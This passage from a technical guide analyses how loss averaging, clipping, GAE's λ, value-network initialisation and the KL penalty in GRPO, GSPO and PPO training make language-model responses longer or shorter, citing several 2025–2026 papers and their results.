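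Under token averaging, long sequences dominate the loss whether they are correct or wrong. A long correct answer gets a larger total boost than a short one, and a long wrong answer gets a larger total penalty. The exact gradient has the same property, so whether responses grow depends on which of the long ones succeed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL training, seems to suggest otherwise. It warns that the common default favors length, and labels token averaging as the rule under which long sequences dominate.

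### Why GSPO can shorten answers

GSPO stands for group sequence policy optimization. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, designed it to stabilize the training of large models, not to control length. They argue that GRPO's probability ratios are too noisy because each one rests on a single sampled token. GSPO uses one ratio for the whole response:

$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

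It then maximizes the average over the group of

$$\min\big(s_iA_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(s_i,\,1-\varepsilon_{\mathrm{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{high}})\,A_i\big)$$

This formula has no visible average over tokens, but the exponent $1/|y_i|$ has the same effect. Leaving out clipping, the gradient for one response is

$$s_iA_i\,\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})$$

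so each token has the weight $A_i/|y_i|$ when the ratio is 1, just as in GRPO. Zheng and colleagues include the exponent to reduce noise and to keep the ratios of short and long responses in the same range. Without it, a change in a few tokens could swing the ratio of the whole response.

Clipping removes single tokens from the update in GRPO and whole responses in GSPO. GSPO's ratio is a kind of average, so it stays very close to 1 and needs tight limits. In experiments on a model fine-tuned from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, Zheng and colleagues let the ratio fall 0.0003 below 1 or rise 0.0004 above it, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO. GSPO clipped roughly 100 times as large a fraction of tokens as GRPO, yet training was more efficient.

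Wrong answers usually reach their limit after a smaller change than correct ones do. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) shows that GSPO, like PPO, applies the upper limit only to responses with a positive advantage and the lower limit only to those with a negative one. The upper limit is usually wider, a practice called clip-higher that *DAPO* introduced so that the probability of unlikely tokens could rise further.

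*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, by Liu and colleagues (not the group behind Dr. GRPO), argues that this shortens responses. Clipping removes more wrong answers than correct ones, so correct answers dominate the update, and among those, division by length favors the short ones.

The toy model shows why the effect requires both division by length and clipping. Suppose a group has four correct and four wrong answers, length is unrelated to correctness, and the policy stops at each token with probability 0.01. With division by length, each correct answer pushes the stop logit up with an average push of 0.037, and each wrong answer pushes it down equally, so the pushes cancel on average. If clipping removes two of the wrong answers at random, an average net push of 0.073 toward shorter responses remains. Under the exact weighting, each answer's expected push is zero, so removing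 two wrong answers has no effect on average.

Clipping probably depends on length, though. A change in only a few tokens moves the average more in a short response, so short responses should reach the clipping limits sooner. Short wrong answers push the toy policy toward longer responses, so losing them to clipping would shorten responses further.

### Removing the division from GSPO

Liu and colleagues' remedy, LUSPO, multiplies each response's term in the GSPO objective by the response's length. This cancels the $1/|y_i|$ in the gradient and leaves the ratio and the clipping unchanged. Comparing GSPO with LUSPO isolates the length term better than comparing GRPO with Dr. GRPO, which also differ in whether they divide by the standard deviation.

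They trained two text models on DAPO-Math-17K, a set of about 17,000 math problems with integer answers. The reward was 1 for a correct answer plus 0.5 for following the required format. Responses within 4,096 tokens of the 32,768-token limit received a penalty of up to 0.3. The table gives average response length on validation problems and accuracy in percent.

| Model and measure | Before RL | GSPO | LUSPO |
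|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base: length | not reported | 2,611 | 3,940 |
| AIME 2024 | 1.6 | 11.8 | 14.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 3.6 | 11.2 | 13.9 |
| MATH500 | 60.8 | 71.0 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct: length | not reported | 6,757 | 11,014 |
| AIME 2024 | 60.0 | 76.7 | 83.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.2 | 59.2 | 76.3 |

LUSPO's responses were 51% longer than GSPO's for the smaller model and 63% longer for the larger one. LUSPO's accuracy was also higher on every benchmark, especially AIME 2025, where LUSPO improved the larger model by 19 points and GSPO improved it by 2.

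Liu and colleagues also trained a third model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which answers questions about images. For this model they compared GRPO as well as GSPO and LUSPO, changing only the loss between runs. Responses grew longer under GRPO, shortened steadily under GSPO and stayed long under LUSPO. Average accuracy over six benchmarks was 44.0% with GRPO, 43.6% with GSPO and 45.6% with LUSPO, although LUSPO scored below GRPO on two of the six.

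### Why the same change had opposite effects

GRPO and GSPO both divide by response length, yet the vision-language model's responses grew longer with one and shorter with the other. The division therefore can't determine the direction alone. It gives short responses more weight, and whether length then increases or decreases depends on whether the short responses that remain in the update are mostly correct or mostly wrong.

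In GRPO, correct and wrong answers carry equal total weight, so dividing each answer's loss by its length can lengthen responses if wrong answers are short or accuracy is low. Removing the division then shortens responses, as it did in Dr. GRPO with small base models. In GSPO, if most of the answers left after clipping are correct, the division mainly rewards short correct answers, so removing it lengthens responses.

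This explanation assumes that clipping removes more wrong answers than correct ones. Liu and colleagues say it does, but don't report how many of each it removed. Accuracy might explain part of the result instead, since in the toy example with two stop logits the division shortens responses when more than half the attempts succeed. The larger text model may well have succeeded that often, but Qwen2.5-7B-Base started from 1.6% on AIME 2024, and removing the division lengthened its responses too. Running GSPO with equal upper and lower limits, or counting the correct and wrong responses that were clipped, would test the explanation directly.

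The effect also depends on the task. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes a model that lists the objects in crowded images. A response that lists around 500 objects can exceed 30,000 tokens, while one that stops early may be a tenth as long and gets a low reward. Early in training, though, the short responses were more likely to have positive advantages. The paper argues that sequence averaging then pushes the policy toward listing fewer objects, which shortens output even without GSPO's clipping. It uses constant normalization to avoid this.

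The reward could be causing LUSPO's longer responses. Without the division, the update follows the reward more closely, so responses should grow if longer solutions are more often correct. LUSPO's higher accuracy is consistent with this. But LUSPO still clips correct and wrong answers unequally, so its update isn't the exact gradient either.

### Balancing correct and wrong answers

In the table of token weights, wrong answers have 56% of the total weight under token averaging but 50% under sequence averaging. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) treats this difference as a bias in token averaging.

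Their derivation assumes a reward of 0 or 1. If $k$ of $G$ answers are correct, GRPO's advantage is $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ for each correct answer and $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$ for each wrong one. Let $\bar T_+$ and $\bar T_-$ be the mean lengths of correct and wrong answers. Let $\bar\delta_+$ and $\bar\delta_-$ be the averages of PPO's term over their tokens, with the advantage factored out. The correct answers contain $k\bar T_+$ tokens, so together they contribute

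$$\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}\;k\,\bar T_+\,\bar\delta_+=\sqrt{k(G-k)}\;\bar T_+\,\bar\delta_+$$

The wrong answers contribute the same expression with a minus sign and their own length and average. With $N$ tokens in the group, token averaging maximizes

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{N}\,\big(\bar T_+\,\bar\delta_+-\bar T_-\,\bar\delta_-\big)$$

If wrong answers are twice as long as correct ones, they get twice the weight. Sequence averaging counts each response once, so the lengths drop out of the expression, but a token in a long response then counts for less than one in a short response.

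Balanced Aggregation is a compromise. It averages over all tokens of the correct answers, does the same for the wrong answers, and combines the two averages in proportion to the number of answers:

$$\frac{k}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{N_+}\sum_{\text{correct}}C_{i,t}\;+\;\frac{G-k}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{N_-}\sum_{\text{wrong}}C_{i,t}$$

where $N_+$ and $N_-$ are the token counts of the two sets. In the example group, every token of a correct answer has a weight of 2.08 thousandths and every token of a wrong answer −1.67. Both kinds of answers have half the total weight, and the 50-token wrong answer no longer gets extra weight per token. In the toy model with a single stop logit, this rule shortens responses whenever wrong answers are longer on average than correct ones, which is also what the exact rule does.

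The exact policy gradient has the same supposed bias as token averaging, because it also sums over tokens and so gives long wrong answers more total weight. Any advantage of Balanced Aggregation must therefore come from something other than matching the exact gradient more closely, such as less noise or smaller harmful updates.

As evidence of the bias, Huang and colleagues show that the loss drifts far above zero under token averaging and stays near zero under the other two rules. But the size of the loss mostly reflects the difference in length. In the example group, when all ratios are 1, the loss is (300 − 240)/540, or about 0.11, under token averaging and zero under the other two rules. You can't tell from a loss above zero which way the gradient points or how noisy it is.

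The accuracy results are more informative. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-1.7B for 500 steps on two sets of mathematics problems, changing only how DAPO averages the loss. The table gives the highest and final accuracy in percent, averaged over six mathematics and coding benchmarks.

| Model and training data | Sequence averaging | Token averaging | Balanced Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
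| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8, then 34.5 | 36.0, then 33.6 | 36.3, then 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1, then 31.7 | 35.4, then 32.9 | 34.2, then 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5, then 44.8 | 48.8, then 43.6 | 49.3, then 47.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1, then 46.1 | 48.4, then 43.5 | 48.8, then 46.4 |

Balanced Aggregation had the best final accuracy in three of the four settings. Token averaging's accuracy fell the most between its peak and the end of training in all four settings, by 2.3, 2.5, 5.2 and 4.9 points, in the order of the table.

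Huang and colleagues conclude that the better of the two standard rules depends on how lengths are distributed. Token averaging should do better when lengths vary widely, because sequence averaging then makes too little use of long responses. Sequence averaging should do better when wrong answers are much longer than correct ones, because token averaging then gives the wrong answers too much influence. Their measurements fit this pattern. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's response lengths varied more than Qwen3-1.7B's, and its wrong and correct answers differed less in length.

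The accuracies fit this explanation only loosely. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DAPO-17k, token averaging gave a peak accuracy only 0.2 points higher than sequence averaging did, and a lower final accuracy. The two models also differ in many ways besides their length distributions, including the limit on response length during training.

### Bias and noise

A biased rule can still train better than an unbiased one if it is less noisy. He, Luo and colleagues (2025) observe in *VL Norm* that a longer response gives a noisier gradient because it adds up more random terms. They sampled 128 responses to one mathematics question from Qwen2.5-7B and found that the squared distance between a response's gradient and the average gradient grew roughly in proportion to the response's length.

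If that holds and responses are independent, token averaging and constant normalization have the same noise relative to the size of the gradient, and sequence averaging never has more. By the formulas, the first two are about 17% noisier than sequence averaging for the example group.

VL Norm multiplies each response's summed gradient by

$$x_i=\frac{1}{M}\cdot\frac{L_i^{-\alpha}}{\sum_jL_j^{-\alpha}}$$

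where $L_i$ is the response's length, $M$ is a constant and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Setting $\alpha=1$ minimizes the noise under their assumptions, and $\alpha=0$ gives constant normalization. He and colleagues call the rule unbiased for every $\alpha$ because the weights always add up to $1/M$.

That conclusion holds only if responses of every length have the same expected gradient, and they don't. In the toy model, a correct answer raises the stop logit if it is shorter than average and lowers it if it is longer. With $\alpha=1$, the weights within a group are proportional to $1/L_i$, as in sequence averaging, so VL Norm's gradient for a single prompt points in the same direction as GRPO's. In the example group, VL Norm lengthens responses for any $\alpha$ above about 0.4. VL Norm does correct the balance between prompts, because a prompt with long responses no longer gets a smaller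 total weight.

VL Norm still worked well in practice. On Countdown, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO reached 86.6% accuracy after 1,000 steps. With VL Norm, it reached the same accuracy after 375 steps and finished 4.6 points higher. The gain could come from less noise, a better balance between prompts, or both, but not from an unbiased gradient.

### Can one weighting be both unbiased and neutral toward length?

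Ding and colleagues argued in July 2026 that no weighting based on length can meet two reasonable demands: that the update follow the exact gradient, and that a response not gain influence just by having more tokens.

Suppose the policy can freely adjust the probabilities of three or more responses. To follow the exact gradient whatever the rewards are, the update must give every response's summed gradient the same weight. To give every response the same total token weight, it must make that weight proportional to $1/L_i$. These requirements conflict unless all responses are equally long.

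How much this matters depends on the assumptions. In *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, Schwab (2026) points out that the analysis by Ding and colleagues relies on explicit assumptions about what the policy can represent (realizability). Schwab also shows when a biased update can still raise the expected reward.

If all correct answers have one length and all wrong answers have another, a small enough update always improves the success rate, even after dividing by length. Dividing by length can prevent this improvement only if lengths vary among the correct answers or among the wrong ones, so a difference in average length between the two groups is not enough.

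Schwab's counterexample has three possible responses to one prompt:

| Response | Length | Probability | Change in its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 100 | 10% | −0.0019 |
| Correct, short | 1 | 10% | +0.0090 |
| Correct, long | 100 | 80% | −0.0071 |

The scores are the adjustable numbers that determine the probabilities. Dividing by length gives the short correct answer 100 times the weight of the others. The short answer gains mostly at the expense of the long correct answer, whose score falls further than the wrong answer's. The wrong answer becomes more likely, so the success rate falls. With these probabilities, the success rate falls once the long responses are about 33 times as long as the short one.

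The damage can be temporary. In Schwab's simulation of a branching process, training with the division lost reward at first, then recovered and overtook training without it. These models are small and their probabilities can be computed exactly, so they show that this can happen but not how common it is in language models.

A different loss can avoid part of the conflict. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) studies a loss that sets a target for each response's log-probability and penalizes the squared error. Dividing each squared error by the response's length leaves the best policy unchanged, because a policy that meets every target has zero loss under any positive weights. If the network can't meet every target, the weights affect which targets it fits most closely. For equal errors, a 100-token response counts ten times as much as a 1,000-token one.

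*Rethinking the Comparison Unit in Sequence-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing the samples instead of the loss, by training on pairs of responses of equal length. The two responses in a pair then have the same relative weight under every averaging rule. But the toy policy can't learn when to stop from such a pair, because the pushes from the two responses cancel. If longer answers really are more often correct, the policy couldn't learn that from equal-length pairs either.

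### What libraries and recipes use

In 2025, the Dr. GRPO paper criticized several code bases, including TRL and verl, for dividing their PPO losses by response length. Both now average over tokens by default in the settings used for GRPO. Hugging Face cites the paper's argument as its reason for leaving out the division. The reference page for TRL's settings, *grpo trainer*, lists DAPO's rule as the default and marks sequence averaging as not recommended. TRL also offers constant normalization and LUSPO.

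verl's *训练配置参数与指标说明*, a Chinese-language guide to its training settings, lists the default. verl also offers constant normalization, but according to its *Trainer Interface*, the program divides by the width of the response array unless the user supplies a number. The documentation advises setting a constant to keep the normalization consistent throughout training.

Sequence averaging is still used. The *Loss Types* documentation for swift, another training library, describes it as the standard GRPO loss. The settings for reproducing GSPO in Hugging Face's *Paper Index* also use it. Combining GSPO's ratio with TRL's default token averaging instead would multiply each response's term by its length, as LUSPO does.

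Published recipes vary as well. Zheng and colleagues report that the Qwen team used GSPO for its Qwen3 models, and *ACLArena* (2026), a study of training agents on a sequence of tasks, uses it at every stage. *Falcon Perception-HD* uses constant normalization. According to Schwab, FlashREINFORCE, which samples only one response per prompt, averages within each response. If a paper reports only that it used GRPO, a reader therefore needs the library version and the loss setting to know whether training divided the loss by response length.

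## Can PPO lengthen answers when every answer fails?

If every answer to a problem fails, GRPO's advantages are all zero, so the rewards don't change the policy. PPO can still change it, because PPO compares each answer with a value network's prediction, which may be wrong. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi and colleagues used PPO to train a model on problems it never solved, and its answers grew longer. They conclude that length growth comes mainly from how RL minimizes its loss, not from a need for longer reasoning. Their argument has a gap, but an inaccurate value network can produce the effect they describe.

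### Generalized advantage estimation

Write $V_t$ for the value network's prediction of the final reward just before token $t$, $T$ for the length of the response and $r$ for the reward, which arrives only at the end. Each step then has an error:

$$\delta_t=V_{t+1}-V_t\ \text{ for } t<T,\qquad \delta_T=r-V_T$$

Before the end, the error is the change in the prediction after one more token. At the end, it is the gap between the reward and the last prediction. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, add up these errors to get an advantage for each token:

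$$A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t}\lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

The decay parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later errors get in a token's advantage. At $\lambda=0$, the advantage is just the token's own error. At $\lambda=1$, the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is $r-V_t$. Many PPO implementations use $\lambda=0.95$.

Suppose a response fails with a reward of −0.5, and the value network predicts 0 at every token. Every error is zero except the last, which is −0.5. With $\lambda=0.95$, the advantage is −0.5 at the last token, −0.30 at 10 tokens before it, and −0.003 at 100 tokens before it. The table shows the sum of the advantages for a short and a long response.

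| Response length | Total, $\lambda=0.95$ | Average, $\lambda=0.95$ | Total, $\lambda=1$ | Average, $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | −9.9 | −0.099 | −50 | −0.5 |
| 1,000 tokens | −10.0 | −0.010 | −500 | −0.5 |

With $\lambda=0.95$, almost all of the penalty falls on the last few dozen tokens. The total penalty therefore hardly depends on the response's length, and the average penalty per token shrinks as the response grows.

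An accurate value network would predict −0.5 at every token. The last error would then be zero too, and so would every advantage, whatever $\lambda$ is. Schulman and colleagues show that $\lambda<1$ biases the gradient only when the value network is inaccurate. Setting $\lambda=1$ removes this bias but makes the gradient noisier.

### Training on problems the model never solves

Fatemi and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on four competition problems from the OlympiadBench dataset. They chose problems that the model consistently failed even with extensive sampling. A correct boxed answer would have earned 1, a wrong one earned −0.5, and a response with no boxed answer earned −1. The model wrote eight responses per problem, each up to 20,000 tokens, and $\lambda$ was 0.95. The reward was −0.5 throughout. As training went on, responses got longer and the loss fell.

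If every response earns −0.5, the expected reward is −0.5 whatever the policy does, so its exact gradient is zero. Any systematic rise in length must come from the optimizer. Even if a few responses had run out of tokens before giving an answer, their lower reward would have pushed the policy to finish sooner, so they can't explain the growth.

Chance is harder to exclude, because a gradient that is zero on average can still be nonzero in any one batch. With 32 responses to four problems, sampling noise could make the length drift. Repeating the run with different random seeds would show whether length reliably increases.

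### The theorem about the loss

Fatemi and colleagues explain the growth with a theorem about the average PPO loss of a response. Let $e=r-V_T$ be the last error, and suppose that the value prediction never changes by more than $\epsilon$ from one token to the next. Then, up to a positive factor,

$$L_{\mathrm{avg}}\approx\begin{cases}-\dfrac{e}{T(1-\lambda)}+O\!\left(\dfrac{\epsilon}{1-\lambda}\right)&\lambda<1\\[2ex]-e+O\!\left(\dfrac{\epsilon T}{2}\right)&\lambda=1\end{cases}$$

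The first case follows from the total weight the last error receives across all tokens. It enters the last token's advantage in full, the previous token's with weight $\lambda$, the one before that with $\lambda^2$, and so on. For a long response these weights add up to $1/(1-\lambda)$, which is 20 when $\lambda=0.95$. Because the loss is then divided by the response length $T$, a failed response has a smaller loss the longer it is. A successful response with a positive last error has a negative loss, which is lowest when the response is short. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favors longer responses after failure and shorter ones after success.

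With $\lambda=1$, the last error counts once for every token, so dividing by $T$ cancels the dependence on length. They warn that the remaining term makes training unstable, because the value network's errors could grow in proportion to length.

Both error terms are worst-case bounds. For a 10,000-token response with a last error of −0.5, the first case guarantees the stated pattern only if the value prediction changes by less than 0.00005 per token. In practice the pattern can hold with larger changes, because rises and falls in the prediction cancel. All the errors in a response add up to $r-V_1$, so the total advantage of a long response is about $20(r-V_1)$, apart from a correction for the first few dozen tokens. With $\lambda=1$, the average advantage is exactly $r$ minus the average prediction, so it can't grow with length as long as the predictions stay within a fixed range.

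The paper's own run with $\lambda=1$ is therefore puzzling. On four OlympiadBench problems, the value network's training targets grew exponentially from around step 100, although the reward stayed at −0.5. The target is $A_t+V_t$, which equals $r$ when $\lambda=1$, so it should have been −0.5 at every token, even with the accumulating value errors to which Fatemi and colleagues attribute the growth. Something else must have entered the calculation, such as an extra reward at each token or a numerical fault. If the run with $\lambda=0.95$ used the same code, the same problem could have affected its response length too.

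### From the loss to the gradient

PPO treats the advantages and lengths of the sampled responses as fixed and changes only the probabilities of their tokens. So, as with GRPO, a smaller loss for long responses doesn't mean that training makes them more likely.

The falling loss in the experiment is also weak evidence. If the value network predicts 0 at the start of the response, the average loss is about 0.002 for a failed response of 5,000 tokens and 0.001 for one of 10,000. Anything that lengthens responses therefore lowers the loss. The loss also falls as the value network learns to predict −0.5, even if length stays the same.

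Suppose again that the toy policy stops at each token with probability 0.01, every response earns −0.5, and the value network predicts 0. The table shows the average push that the gradient from one response gives the stop logit. A negative push makes responses longer. Only the signs are comparable between columns.

| | Sum over tokens | Divided by response length |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda=1$ | 0 | −0.018 |
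| $\lambda=0.95$ | −0.42 | −0.021 |

With $\lambda=1$ and a plain sum, the penalties on the end token and on the decisions to continue cancel on average, as they do under the exact gradient. With $\lambda=0.95$, the end token still gets the full penalty, but most decisions to continue get almost none, so stopping becomes less likely. The value network estimates an unfinished response at 0 and a finished one at −0.5, so the update favors delaying the end token.

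The toy model thus supports Fatemi and colleagues' conclusion, but for a different reason than theirs. Their theorem assumes averaging over each response, which lengthens failed responses even with $\lambda=1$ but isn't necessary when $\lambda$ is below 1. In both cases, failed responses get longer only if the value network overestimates. If it predicted −0.5, all four entries would be zero, and if it predicted −0.8, the three negative entries would become positive and responses would get shorter.

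The explanation therefore depends on how long the overestimate lasts. The value network starts near zero, and a constant −0.5 is about the simplest function it could learn. Fatemi and colleagues argue that a penalty for moving away from its previous predictions keeps its output permanently between zero and the true value. But if the penalty is relative to the predictions from one step earlier, it only slows learning, because those predictions move too. The network would then settle at −0.5, and the effect on length would fade. Starting the same run with a value network already trained to predict −0.5 would test this.

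Evidence from methods without a value network is mixed. *NGRPO* compares its method with one that gives every wrong answer a fixed penalty, and training with that penalty produced the longest responses on evaluation problems. The paper's own method adds an imaginary perfect answer to each group, so the real answers get negative advantages even when they all fail. With this method, responses got shorter at first and then held steady. So penalizing failures doesn't always lengthen responses, although these runs also included problems the models could solve.

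### Training on solvable problems

The theorem suggests that responses should get shorter once the model starts to succeed. Fatemi and colleagues therefore propose training the model in two phases, first on hard problems, to improve its reasoning, and then on problems it solves at least occasionally, to make it concise. They tested the second phase by training two DeepSeek-R1 distilled models with PPO for fewer than 60 steps on only eight problems from the MATH training set.

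| Model and benchmark | Accuracy before, after (%) | Length before, after (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, MATH500 | 84.2, 81.0 | 4,842, 1,965 |
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 32.5, 30.0 | 12,104, 6,752 |
| 1.5B, AMC 2023 | 70.6, 69.4 | 7,847, 2,936 |
| 1.5B, MMLU-STEM | 40.6, 53.1 | 2,597, 821 |
| 7B, MATH500 | 92.9, 90.3 | 3,718, 2,041 |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 53.3, 51.7 | 10,510, 6,632 |
| 7B, AMC 2023 | 89.4, 88.1 | 5,674, 3,220 |
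| 7B, MMLU-STEM | 50.7, 58.1 | 1,093, 701 |

The smaller model's responses became 54% shorter on average across the four benchmarks, and the larger model's became 40% shorter. Accuracy fell by 1.2 to 3.2 points on all three mathematics benchmarks and rose on MMLU-STEM, which contains multiple-choice science and engineering questions. The researchers picked checkpoints with short responses and reasonable accuracy, so the results in the table come from a favorable point in training.

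The result is useful in practice, but it doesn't test the theorem well, because the reward alone could have shortened the responses. Before this training, the 1.5B model's correct answers on AIME 2024 averaged 7,462 tokens and its wrong ones 14,269. When correct answers are so much shorter, the exact gradient of the expected reward can shorten responses even if the loss adds no bias toward short ones.

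Another of the paper's experiments fits this simpler explanation better. Fatemi and colleagues trained on three sets of four AIME problems, which the model initially solved 37.5%, 25% and 16% of the time. Accuracy rose and responses got shorter on every set. Under the PPO reward scheme, the average reward began at −0.26 or lower on the hardest set and at −0.125 or lower on the middle set. With a value network that starts near zero, the theorem's mechanism should have lengthened responses on both sets at first. GRPO also shortened responses on all three sets, although it has no value network and no $\lambda$.

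### When value errors shorten responses

In larger experiments, a badly initialized value network made responses shrink instead of grow. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics after fine-tuning it on a few dozen examples of long reasoning. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. They used $\lambda=0.95$ and no KL penalty. Soon after PPO training began, responses became much shorter and accuracy fell.

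Yuan and colleagues traced the collapse to the common practice of initializing the value network from a reward model. A reward model is trained to score finished responses, and it tends to score an unfinished response lower the earlier it breaks off. The predicted value therefore rises as a response proceeds, which gives early tokens positive advantages. They argue that this biases the policy toward early tokens and shortens its responses.

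This explanation is incomplete, because most early tokens continue the response, and making them more likely should not by itself shorten it. The effect on length depends on how the advantage of stopping compares with the advantage of continuing from the same point. Suppose every response receives a reward of −0.5, and the value prediction climbs steadily from −1.5 at the start to −0.5 at token 100. A response that stops at token 20, where the prediction is −1.3, gets an advantage of 0.8 for its end token. A response that continues to token 100 gets an advantage of only about 0.2 at token 20, because $\lambda=0.95$ gives little weight to increases more than a few dozen tokens ahead. The update therefore favors stopping early, even though both responses receive the same reward.

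Yuan and colleagues prevented the collapse by training the value network before the policy. They froze the policy and trained the network to predict the actual rewards of the policy's responses. When they then started PPO, the collapse no longer occurred. *VAPO* (2025), which describes a later PPO system from the same company, ByteDance, includes an ablation that removes only this step. The full system scored 60 on AIME 2024, but without value pretraining it scored 11 and collapsed in the same way as ordinary PPO. The reward was the same in both cases, so the starting state of the value network must have caused the difference.

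Value errors can also persist during training, because $\lambda$ affects the value network's targets. With $\lambda=0.95$, the final reward has a weight of about 0.006 for a prediction 100 tokens from the end, so training fits early predictions mostly to later ones. Yuan and colleagues used $\lambda=1$ for these targets and a lower $\lambda$ for the policy's advantages. When *VAPO* used the same $\lambda$ for both, its score fell from 60 to 33.

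*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) points out that a fixed $\lambda$ also makes the policy's advantage estimates for early tokens depend more on intermediate value predictions as responses grow. *VAPO* instead sets $\lambda=1-1/(0.05\,T)$, which gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. The last error then reaches back over roughly the final 5% of a response instead of the final 20 tokens. Using a fixed $\lambda$ lowered VAPO's score to 45. VAPO's responses also grew longer than DAPO's, but the two systems differ in too many ways to attribute this to $\lambda$.

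### How accurate value networks are

Value networks often fail to track how the chance of success changes within a long response. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) estimated the true chance of success at nine points in each response by sampling 128 continuations from each point, then checked whether PPO's value network got the direction of change right. For Qwen3-8B-Base, it was right 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end, no better than guessing. In one solution, a false claim cut the chance of success by 99 percentage points, while the network's prediction rose slightly.

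A similar problem appears in the examples in *SPPO* (2026), where the predictions for correct and wrong responses typically stayed mixed together until the last few tokens. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) calls the problem value flattening and links it partly to training on every token, because neighboring tokens produce nearly the same update.

None of these three findings includes a measurement of length, but the toy model suggests how a flat value network would affect it. Suppose the policy solves a problem a quarter of the time, correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, and the value network predicts 0.25 at every token. The end token then has an advantage of 0.75 in a correct answer and −0.25 in a wrong one. Wrong answers are three times as common, so the effects on a single stop logit cancel. But if the policy can partly detect that an attempt is failing, $\lambda<1$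 makes wrong answers longer and correct ones shorter, much as dividing by length does in GRPO. This could happen even when the value network's predictions are right on average.

### Growth with $\lambda=1$

Large PPO runs can lengthen responses without any bias from the value network. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters using $\lambda=1$, a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty. Length and reward rose together at every size. The policy took only one update step per batch, so clipping had no effect either.

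Hu and colleagues also compared values of $\lambda$. With $\lambda=1$, the reward rose quickly and length stayed stable, while with $\lambda=0.95$ the reward rose slowly and length fluctuated. Fatemi and colleagues instead call $\lambda<1$ critical for robust training. Yuan and colleagues also got better results below 1, with AIME scores of 41.3 at 0.95, 41.9 at 0.99 and 29.4 at 1. The way each value network was initialized may explain part of the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues pretrained theirs, which limits the bias from a lower $\lambda$, whereas Hu and colleagues started with a random output layer.

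Responses in Open-Reasoner-Zero must therefore have grown longer for another reason. The reward could have caused the growth if longer solutions were more often correct. The division by response length that Liu and colleagues found in the project's code could also have caused it.

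## What does the KL penalty do to length?

The KL penalty usually restrains length growth, because a longer response has more tokens on which the policy can differ from the reference model. The strength of this effect depends on how the program estimates the divergence and where it applies the penalty. With some sampling settings, the penalty can reward longer responses.

### A sum over tokens

Because the log-ratio between two models is a sum over tokens, so is the divergence over whole responses. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, write it as

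$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}D_t\right]$$

where $D_t$ is the divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities at step $t$. None of these terms is negative, so extra tokens can add to the charge but never reduce it. If the models differ by 0.01 per token, a 10,000-token response accumulates a divergence of 100. With a coefficient of 0.001, that costs 0.1 in reward, compared with the 1 that a correct answer earns.

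Whether shorter responses incur a smaller KL penalty depends on where the policy and the reference model differ. Suppose the reference stops at each token with probability 0.01, so its responses average 100 tokens. In one case, the policy can differ from the reference only in when it stops. In the other, the policy has also learned from the reward never to use exclamation marks, which make up 1% of the reference's non-stop tokens. The table gives the KL divergence for three average lengths.

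| Policy's average length | Same wording | No exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| 100 tokens | 0 | 0.99 |
| 200 tokens | 0.31 | 2.31 |

If the policy keeps the reference model's wording, the penalty only holds length near the reference model's, and it would lengthen responses that had become shorter. If the policy avoids exclamation marks, each token that continues the response adds another 0.01 to the divergence, because the reference model is less likely to get through a long response without an exclamation mark than a short one. The divergence is then lowest at an average length of about 50 tokens. The reward is the same at every length in both cases, so any change in length is optimizer-driven.

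### Estimating the divergence from samples

A training program can't sum over every possible response, so it estimates the divergence from the responses it has sampled. The simplest estimator, K1, is the log-ratio of the sampled token's probabilities, the quantity that DPO scales to get its implicit reward. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, describes less noisy alternatives, now known as K2 and K3. With $r=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t)/\pi_\theta(y_t)$, the three are

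$$K_1=-\log r,\qquad K_2=\tfrac12(\log r)^2,\qquad K_3=r-1-\log r$$

Suppose that after a finished answer, the policy stops with probability 20% and the reference model stops with probability 30%, and that all other tokens count as a single token.

| Sampled token | Policy | Reference | K1 | K2 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End token | 20% | 30% | −0.405 | 0.082 | 0.095 |
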